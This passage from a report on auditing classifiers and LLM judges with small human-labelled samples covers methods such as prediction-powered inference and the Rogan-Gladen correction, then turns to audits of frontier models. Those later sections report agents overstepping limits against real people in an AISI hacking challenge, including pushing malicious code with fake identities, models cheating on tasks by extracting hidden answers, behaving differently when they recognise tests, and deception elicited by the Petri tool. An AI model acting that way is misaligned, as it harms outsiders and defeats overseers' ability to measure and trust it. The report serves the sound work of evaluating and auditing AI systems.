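The savings were smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because the second classifier was trained on a different forum. The 84% for r/legaladvice is probably a poor measure of personal attacks, since moderators there also remove many off-topic comments. The figures also combine removals by people and by software, while the Act's requirement covers only software.

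The published intervals look much too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the paper reports a share of 1.5%, or six of 400 labelled comments, with a margin of only 0.25 percentage points. By the paper's formula, six such comments in eight groups of 50 give a margin of at least 1.1 points, however they are spread across the groups. The upper limit on recall for that forum would then range from about 74% to 95%, rather than the published 81% to 86%. The numbers of labels in the table are probably too low as well, because they assume the share is at the bottom of the published interval. Reporting recall still looks affordable for a company of Reddit's size, but 400 labels per forum are not enough.

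### Reading a platform's error rate

Because the Act does not specify a method, two platforms with identical filters could report very different numbers. Wei and colleagues suggest that a platform might test either all visible posts or only those that users have reported. Reported posts contain more violations and are easier to sample, but testing only those posts misses violations that nobody reported.

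A platform could also calculate an error rate from successful appeals, without an audit set. Suppose software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and users successfully appeal 5% of those wrong removals. The platform reverses 5,000 removals and can report an error rate of 0.5%, although 10% of the removals were wrong. The figure also leaves out every violation that the software missed.

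Even when an accuracy figure comes from an audit set, readers need to know the sample size and how the posts were labelled. An accuracy of 99% on 500 posts has a 95% interval from 97.7% to 99.7%. If moderators saw the software's decision while labelling those posts, the true accuracy could be well below that range. Agreement between two blind reviewers would give some idea of how reliable the labels are.

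A platform would also need to publish the size of each group it sampled, how many posts it labelled in that group and how many of those broke the rules. Outsiders could then recompute the interval, as they can with the Reddit figures.

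## Statistical methods that combine a few human labels with many machine labels

A judge model can label every post on a platform at little cost, but its mistakes may all bias the result in the same direction. Statisticians use expert labels on some of the posts to correct the judge's average. The corrected result is valid even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge saves very little human labelling. This is a better use of expert labels than what researchers usually do. According to Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, they compare the judge with experts on whatever items are convenient, and if the two agree often enough, they discard the expert labels and report the judge's scores alone.

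### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers people would accept. A judge model labels 100,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. People then label another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same pool, without seeing the judge's labels.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 360 | 10 | 370 |
| People reject | 45 | 85 | 130 |
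| Total | 405 | 95 | 500 |

The judge accepts 81% of these 500 answers and people accept 74%, so the judge is about 7 points too generous. Taking 7 points off the 80% gives an estimate of 73%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name. In general,

estimate = (average machine label on the large set) + (average of human minus machine label on the small set).

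The variance also has two parts, where N is the number of machine-labelled items and n the number that people labelled:

variance = Var(machine) / N + Var(human − machine) / n.

With 100,000 machine labels, the first part is almost zero. The second is small if people and the judge usually agree, because then most of the differences are zero. In the example, the 95% margin is 2.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 74% with a margin of 3.8 points, and matching the combined estimate's margin would take about 900 human labels.

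The method assumes nothing about how the judge works or how accurate it is. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked it independently and found that its intervals were valid, while an earlier method's were valid only under very strong assumptions.

But valid intervals can still be wide. With a bad enough judge they are wider than the intervals from human labels alone, because the judge's random errors add noise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ:

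estimate = human average on the small set + λ · (machine average on the large set − machine average on the small set).

In this form, the judge's labels serve only to check whether the small set was typical. The judge accepted 81% of the small set and 80% of the large one, so the answers people labelled were slightly better than average, and the human estimate of 74% should be lowered slightly. λ scales this correction, with a λ of 1 giving the original method and a λ of 0 ignoring the judge. With unlimited machine labels, the best λ is the covariance of the human and machine labels divided by the variance of the machine labels. Here it is 0.78, which gives an estimate of 73.2% with a margin of 2.7 points.

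### How many human labels a judge can save

With the best weight and unlimited machine labels, n human labels are worth

n / (1 − r²)

human labels without a judge, where r is the correlation between human and machine labels.

| Correlation r | Gain | What 500 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 667 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 980 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times | 1,389 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 2,632 |
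| 0.95 | 10.3 times | 5,128 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can beat this limit when the labels are yes-or-no, the samples are random and the method uses only each item's labels.

The correlation can be much lower than the agreement rate. In the chatbot example, people and the judge agree on 89% of answers, but r is only 0.70. If people accept 95% of answers and a judge rejects 5% at random, the two agree about 90% of the time and have the same average, but the correlation is zero, so the judge's labels carry no information about the human labels and save no human labelling.

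Kim turns the limit into a planning formula. An auditor first works out n*, the number of human labels the audit would need without a judge. With N machine labels, the number of human labels needed is then

n = (1 − r²) / (1/n* − r²/N).

If n* is 200 and r² is 0.7, 2,000 machine labels reduce the human labels needed to 65, and no number of machine labels can reduce them below n*(1 − r²), which is 60. Adding machine labels helps little when the judge is weak. With n* at 100 and r² at 0.1, doubling the machine labels from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels only from 95 to 92, whereas with r² at 0.8 it reduces them from 33 to 25.

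The auditor has to guess r² from a pilot study, and guessing too high leaves the audit with too few human labels. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but r² is actually 0.5, the 65 human labels are equivalent to about 126, not the planned 200.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the older Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses a judge's error rates to adjust its scores. Its example is a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. The judge's score is 60% when the true share of good answers is 50%, and 84% when the true share is 90%. Its scores are too high for bad models and too low for good ones, so they understate the gap between them.

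People label a calibration set, which is used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The interval then allows for chance variation in three numbers: the judge's score, its sensitivity and its specificity. With unlimited machine labels only the last two matter, so Lee and colleagues ask how many good and how many bad answers the calibration set should contain. They begin with a pilot of about ten of each and estimate the judge's error rates. They then aim for

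bad answers / good answers ≈ (1/p − 1) · √(error rate on bad answers / error rate on good answers),

where p is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The rule collects more of the kind that is common or that the judge often gets wrong.

Suppose this judge accepts half of a very large set, so the corrected share of good answers is 33%. For 200 calibration labels, the rule gives a split of about 127 bad answers and 73 good ones. The margin is then 9.6 points, compared with 10.5 for an equal split. However, nobody knows which answers are bad until they are labelled, so filling the quota may require extra labels. A random sample of 200 would contain about 133 bad and 67 good answers, which gives an equally small margin in this case.

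If the auditor ignored the judge and used the 200 random labels directly, the margin would be 6.5 points. The correction has made things worse. Lee and colleagues work out when it helps, assuming unlimited machine labels and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both q. It beats human labels alone only if the true share θ satisfies

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | True shares for which the correction beats human labels alone |
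|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1.04% to 98.96% |

They also estimated the error rates of several judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot responses. According to the conference poster by Lee and colleagues, none was yet accurate enough for the correction to outperform the alternative, though the stronger judges came closer.

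In *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, the job site Indeed estimated what share of poor job recommendations linked to work experience it could fix with information its system could already represent. A language model labelled about 4,000 records and put the share at 56.4%. People checked about 100 records, and Indeed used their labels to estimate the model's sensitivity at 73.5% and its specificity at 77.8%. Correcting for these error rates raised the estimated share to 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If those 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given a margin of about 9 points either way, about half the corrected estimate's margin. Indeed used the result only as a rough guide to its next investment, which seems right given the wide interval.

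### Which correction is better

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even unweighted prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, prediction-powered inference with the best weight has the smallest variance that any standard method can reach.

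Rogan-Gladen does badly because it divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which magnifies every error in the estimated rates. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time in both classes, its intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted method's.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each pair of models had between 414 and 494 votes, and the methods were given a random tenth of them. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2.

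| Method | Average width of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Prediction-powered, no weight | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

Without correction, some intervals did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits of the data. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide excludes almost none of the possible values.

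Even in the best row, the judges seem to have saved no labelling. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give a width of about 0.23 to 0.26. Based on the judges' published error rates, the most accurate judge could have added the equivalent of about a quarter more human labels, and the least accurate about 2% more. The gains are probably small partly because votes on Chatbot Arena are a matter of taste, which no judge can predict well. A task with clear right answers could give a much higher correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones.

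### Choosing which items people label

The standard methods send a random set of items to people. An auditor can instead send more of the items that the judge finds difficult, as long as every item has a known chance of selection above zero. The estimate becomes

(1/N) · Σ [machine label + (human label − machine label) / chance of selection],

where the second term counts only for items that people labelled. If people label 20% of the difficult items and 2% of the easy ones, each correction to a difficult item counts 5 times and each correction to an easy item 50 times. One unexpected mistake among the easy items can therefore move the result a lot. If easy items had no chance of selection, mistakes among them would never show up.

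Kim calculates how many human labels an auditor can save by labelling groups at different rates. Suppose half of 1,000 items come from a group where r² is 0.8 and half from a group where it is 0.3, and the auditor wants the precision that 200 human labels alone would give. The best design uses 33 human labels in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Labelling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. In Kim's examples, the saving reached 12.9% when r² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but was barely 2% when r² was 0.6 and 0.3. A poor design can waste far more labels than the best one saves. For example, using 150 labels in the first group and 45 in the second gives the same precision as the best design but takes about twice as many labels.

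Differences between groups can be large. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which kappa between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same conversations.

*Metric Match* (2026) describes a more ambitious way to choose which items people label. Several other models label every item, and a program uses their labels in place of human ones to pick the subset for people to label. This could work well if the models' mistakes differ from the judge's. If the models and the judge make the same mistakes, the models' labels won't show where human labels are most needed. A random sample doesn't have this weakness, so it looks like the safer choice for a certificate that somebody may challenge.

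*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the items for human labelling at random. It also recommends writing and adjusting the judge's prompt on separate data, just as auditors keep their items out of a classifier's training. If r² is below 0.2, it advises dropping the judge, or improving it and checking it again on new data. At that level, the judge adds at most as much precision as 25% more human labels would. The paper also recommends at least 30 human labels per measure. That may be enough for the formulas to work, but it is far too few for most audits, since 30 labels alone give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points when the true share is near one half. Even a judge with an r² of 0.8 would only reduce this to about 8 points.

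*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents confidence intervals that, unlike ordinary ones, stay valid even if the auditor stops as soon as the result looks good. It also uses the machine labels to choose which items people review next.

### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that matters most for new models. If the judge grades correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then r² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at most double the effective number of human labels, however many items it grades.

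An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 95 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge is most useful if it rejects all five wrong answers and its five mistakes are rejections of correct answers. Only half of the ten answers it rejects are then wrong, r² is 0.47, and the gain is a factor of 1.9. Any other pattern of five mistakes gives a smaller gain.

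The same limit applies to ordinary classifiers. The message filter sorts 98.9% of messages correctly, so a judge that is no more accurate than the filter can at most halve the number of human labels needed to measure the filter's accuracy.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no scores, a random sample and an unbiased method. Its main condition is that the judge is right no more often than the model. This is natural when grading an answer is about as hard as giving one. It fails when grading is much easier, for instance when a program can check the answer, or when the judge is much stronger than the model. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to ten.

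Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helps somewhat. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. The gain rose for every model, but it stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and only slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. With yes-or-no grades, the gain exceeded two only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses, the gain with GPT-4 as the judge was sometimes close to two but never above it. These models are old, but the problem remains with newer judges because the newest model is often better than any judge available to grade it.

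Without a correction, a judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and several models get right everything the judge does, plus some questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own. The best model has the most of them, so it receives the lowest score.

### Rare positives

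A judge is much less useful when the class is rare. The table shows the largest possible gain from a judge with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In every row, this judge agrees with people on 99% of items.

| Share of items that are positive | r² | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 25 times |
| 10% | 0.90 | 9.7 times |
| 1% | 0.49 | 2.0 times |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 1.1 times |

Only about 0.1% of the message filter's unflagged messages are harmful, so nearly everything this excellent judge labels as harmful in that pool would be a false alarm. The judge would therefore reduce the human labelling needed to estimate the number of misses by only about a tenth, and measured sensitivity depends mostly on that number.

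The judge is more useful for finding harmful messages than for correcting an average. In the unflagged pool, it would classify about 10,800 messages as harmful, including 990 of the 1,000 real misses. By labelling 500 of those 10,800 messages, people could estimate the number of misses in the whole group to within about 270. They would still have to sample the other 970,000 messages, and even if they labelled 4,500 of those and found none harmful, there could be about 650 more misses. The upper limit on all the misses would then be about 1,900, not much below the 2,290 from 5,000 random labels without a judge. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about messages that both the filter and the judge classify as harmless.

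Rare disagreements also require an exact method, because the usual interval has zero width if people agree with the judge on every item they check. Suppose a judge checks a million of a classifier's decisions and marks 0.2% of them wrong. To certify an error rate below 1%, the auditor has to show that less than 0.8% of all the decisions are ones the judge accepts but people would mark wrong. This still takes 373 random human labels with no such case among them. Without a judge, a classifier with a true error rate of 0.2% would need 628 human labels for an 87% chance of passing.

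### Old calibration sets and wrong human labels

The correction assumes that the calibration set resembles the items under audit. A fresh random sample of those items satisfies this assumption, but people often reuse an old set. For Lee and colleagues' judge, suppose that 70% of the answers in the old calibration set were good and the judge accepted 72%, but only 50% of the new answers are good and it accepts 60%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 2-point excess measured on the old set and gives an estimate of 58%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, 50%, because it assumes only that the judge's error rates stay the same.

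This is the main argument for the older method, and it may be why the conference summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* says only that the newer approach is "often, though not always" more reliable. But error rates change too. The judge will probably make more mistakes if the new answers are longer or cover harder subjects, and then both corrections fail. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, but this helps only with recorded differences. A new random sample of even 100 human labels would show whether an old calibration set is badly out of date.

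All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. If a judge is perfect and people wrongly reject 3% of all answers, the method lowers a correct score by 3 points. Extra machine labels then narrow the interval around the wrong number. If reviewers can see the judge's labels and go along with its mistakes, the correction is too small. In the chatbot example, if reviewers had accepted two-thirds of the judge's mistakes in each direction, the 7-point correction would have shrunk to about 2.3 points.

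Dorner and colleagues point out that their results cover any biased grader, including poorly instructed crowd workers. The limit on the gain therefore also applies when an expert rechecks a random sample of ordinary reviewers' labels. If the expert's labels and the reviewers' labels have a correlation of 0.9, 200 expert labels are worth up to about 1,050. At the 0.1% prevalence of the unflagged pool, though, 200 expert labels would be worth only about 220, even if the reviewers had 99% sensitivity and specificity.

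## Audits of frontier model behaviour: which limits carry over

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An auditor of its behaviour might check whether it deceives users, cheats on tasks or attacks computers that are off limits. The item under audit is usually a run, in which the model answers a question or works alone on a task for minutes or hours. The label records whether the model did what the auditor is worried about.

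The certificates for the message filter relied on four assumptions: the pool of items is fixed, the sample from it is random, the items are independent of each other, and people can settle the labels. All four are harder to meet with frontier models, although auditors of these models also have some advantages that the auditor of a message filter lacks.

### What a thousand clean runs rule out

Auditing for rare behaviour takes very large samples even when all four assumptions hold. By the rule of three, an audit that finds no failures in 1,000 random runs rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate just below that limit still means nearly 3,000 failures a day.

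| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Many real tests are at the small end of this table. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

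Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. That interval would be right for one model that AISI had run 122 times under the same conditions. But the published counts imply very different results for different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
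| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The pooled rate therefore depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as many times, with the same share of bad runs, the pooled rate would have been about 11.5%.

Conditions also differed between runs. AISI used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make this sort of behaviour more likely, but it also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the right instructions.

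The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. If the nine bad runs of Mythos 5 count as only three independent bad runs out of 14, the model's interval widens to between 5% and 51%. The rate among agents that find each other's accounts also differs from the rate for an agent working alone, but it might be more relevant because many copies of a deployed model share the same internet.

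### The same model under different prompts

Unlike the filter's million messages, a model's future runs do not exist at the time of the audit, and how often they go wrong depends on what users and developers put in the prompt.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that picks up one narrow bad habit, such as giving reckless financial advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight reckless answers and then asked it 64 broad questions. The model's answers were misaligned 30.6% of the time when the reckless answers were presented as examples of an assistant's replies, but only 0.6% of the time when they were presented as excerpts from documents.

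In another experiment, users explicitly told the model to continue the reckless pattern, and it gave misaligned answers 53.3% of the time. When a system message marked the text as untrusted evidence, none of 105 answers were misaligned. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no gap between examples and documents.

A failure rate for a frontier model means little without a description of the prompts used to measure it. It also needs a date, because companies can change a model without changing its name. For this reason, Liu and colleagues recorded when they made each run.

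Answers that share a prompt also tend to be right or wrong together. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten sets of reckless financial answers, and the gap between examples and documents ranged from 11 to 41 points. They collected 640 answers in each format. If those answers had been independent, the margin of error on the average gap of 30 points would have been about 3.6 points. The published interval, which accounts for shared questions and shared sets, runs from 19.8 to 41.1, so the 640 answers per format gave about as much precision as 75 independent ones would have.

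### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

When a test finds no failures, a failure count can't distinguish queries that nearly produced one from queries that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, the request has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, although a single try would almost certainly look safe. The paper estimates this probability by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

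Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They first turn each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The method then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top of many distributions. Extending the line gives the forecast for a larger deployment. Every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the original probability.

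Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 has a probability of about one in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one in 60.

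The chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

and it can be high even if no single query is dangerous. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the test and deployment sizes they tried.

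However, the average error across those sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

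They also forecast how strongly different system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to the model, would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the test had pushed the chance of such an answer above 50%, forecasts of the highest chance in deployment were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

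The method gives no confidence interval, so it can't support a certificate. It also assumes that deployment queries are like test queries. In the experiments both came from the same model following the same prompt, while real attackers change their approach when it fails. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. The method seems valuable as a warning, because it can show a developer that a model with no failures in testing will probably fail at scale. Reassuring forecasts are less useful, because some of them were far wrong.

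### Tests that the model recognises

Auditors sample at random so that the runs they check resemble the rest. This fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in the test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test runs and always behaves well in those. If an audit finds no failures in 1,000 runs, only 100 of them are evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If the model recognises every test, the audit sets no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

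METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Anthropic had found a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and expected some of that model's scores in extreme or implausible scenarios to slightly understate its bad behaviour.

The bias can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in ordinary use. AISI is not yet certain how far the agents in its hacking challenge believed the scenario was fictional. An agent that mistakes a real software maintainer for part of the exercise might do things to that person that it otherwise would not.

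Test awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR found fairly overt cheating and concealment in GPT-5.6 Sol. This gave it some reassurance, since a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR says nobody can check for this through traditional pre-release testing, because the check requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

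### Searching for failures

Many auditors of frontier models look for failures where they expect to find them, rather than sampling at random. This is sensible when a random sample would probably contain no failures.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates the search. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the tested model disables a monitoring system before recommending an expensive treatment. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the software the tested model can use. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. In a pilot with 111 instructions and 14 models, Petri elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

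A search like this can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. The share of transcripts with a failure depends on the instructions and how hard the auditor pushes, and Anthropic says the overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss others because it looks in the wrong place.

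When an auditor model searches for failures by improvising each message, the probability that it reaches any particular conversation is unknown, so reweighting can't turn its results into a failure rate.

### Checking a judge of misalignment

Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to identify misaligned answers, and they checked its labels unusually thoroughly. They drew 320 answers at random, 80 from each of four conditions. Two people labelled the answers without seeing the condition or Claude's label, and a third settled their six disagreements. Kappa between the first two people was 0.92.

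The judge caught 40 of the 47 misaligned answers, a sensitivity of 0.851 (interval 0.732 to 0.953). It wrongly flagged three of the other 273 answers, a specificity of 0.989 (interval 0.976 to 1). Of its 43 flags, 93% were correct.

That precision comes from a sample in which 15% of the answers were misaligned. If only 0.1% were, the same judge would correctly flag 851 answers in a million and wrongly flag about 11,000. Only about 7% of its flags would be right, and it would flag nearly 12 times as many answers as were actually misaligned.

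All three false alarms came from the conditions meant to provoke misalignment, and none from the 159 harmless answers in the document conditions, so the judge might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers. But zero out of 159 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.9%. To show that at least half of the judge's flags would be right at a prevalence of 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,500 harmless answers with no false alarms.

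A second check suggests that a judge's sensitivity in one setting is a poor guide to its sensitivity in another. One person labelled 80 answers from the later experiments, including those in which users told the model to continue the harmful pattern. The person confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags and found 20 more failures among the other 66 answers. The person marked all 11 of Gemini's labelled answers to instructions to continue as failures, while the judge had flagged two of them.

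These 20 failures can't be turned into a miss rate, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included many hard cases. The single rater may also have been stricter than the earlier ones. The comparison between conditions remained valid, since the rater found no failures in the sampled control answers. The failure rates for these experiments are probably too low, by an unknown amount.

### When the result depends on what counts as cheating

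Sometimes people can see exactly what a model did and still have to decide how to score it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

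| How METR scores an attempt to cheat | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of the three figures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest is so long that METR's tasks can't measure it reliably. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

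More runs would narrow the intervals but would not make the three figures agree, because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success comes closer to measuring what it can get done by any means. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise.

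METR instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that people should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures how often models try to cheat on its hacking tests. In each test, the model must find a hidden string of characters within set rules, and a judge model checks the run for breaches. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%.

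AISI presents its results as lower bounds because the judge may miss some cheating. It estimated how much by testing the judge on examples that people had found by hand. Those examples are probably easier to recognise than the ones nobody found, so the judge may miss more than AISI estimated.

AISI also asked the models about their cheating. Their answers described it as wrong less than half the time and sometimes as allowed, possibly because the models had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating. An auditor therefore has to look at what the model did, which takes longer than reading its account.

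### Cheap runs and outcomes a program can check

An auditor can run a model repeatedly, whereas a real message arrives only once. If a program can also decide whether each run failed, the number of runs isn't limited by how much people can read. A hundred thousand runs with no failures would then rule out failure rates above 0.003% at 95% confidence, without any human labels.

Programs are good at spotting definite events, such as a connection to a forbidden address. In the July hacking challenge, the first sign of trouble was an automatic alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI declared an incident after people read what the agent was doing, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

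A program that checks only the result can't detect whether the model cheated. AISI's tests can confirm automatically that a model has found the hidden string, but people still have to check how it did so. A program also detects only what someone thought to look for, and AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people.

Repeating a prompt also reduces uncertainty only about that prompt. Ten thousand runs on each of ten prompts give a precise failure rate for those ten but very little information about an eleventh.

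### Comparing models without reference labels

A buyer may only need to know which of two models is safer. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that must choose a model although nobody has published a suitable safety test in Norwegian. For each scenario in a fixed set, their tool, SimpleAudit, has an auditor model hold a conversation with each candidate. A judge model grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the average is rescaled to a score out of 100.

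They require three things of such a tool instead of agreement with human labels: it must detect a known difference in safety, its scores must depend more on the tested model than on the auditor or judge, and repeated runs must give similar scores.

The known difference was between ordinary models and copies altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because two models a buyer would seriously consider are likely to be much more alike.

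The tested model explained more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge did. Its partial η² (a measure of how much of the variation a factor explains once the others are accounted for) was 0.52, against 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. When GPT-5 was allowed to act as auditor and judge, the choice of auditor mattered almost as much as the choice of tested model, with values of about 0.39 and 0.46 respectively.

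The evidence that scores are stable is weaker than it looks. Gautam and colleagues report that, for the ordinary models, the score from one run differed from the average of all ten runs by 8.3 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. But those nine runs are among the ten. Leaving one run out moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, and a ninth of 8.3 is 0.9, so the second figure would be much smaller than the first however unstable the scores were. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the difference between two models with ten runs each has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Gautam and colleagues base their advice to buyers on differences of 5 to 20 points, and the smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

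They also compared small judges with GPT-5. The smallest gave a pass or a "low" rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Two larger ones did so in about 10% of those cases, and GPT-5 did so in 4% when it judged them again. Because these percentages use GPT-5's first ratings as the reference, they don't measure how often GPT-5 is wrong.

Gautam and colleagues caution that the scores support comparisons between models tested with the same scenarios, auditor and judge, but do not show that any model is safe. In the Norwegian case, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk.

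### Models with planted behaviours

Nobody can count the failures an audit missed in an ordinary model. But researchers can train a model to misbehave in a known way and check whether an audit detects the misbehaviour, much as airports test screeners with fake weapons.

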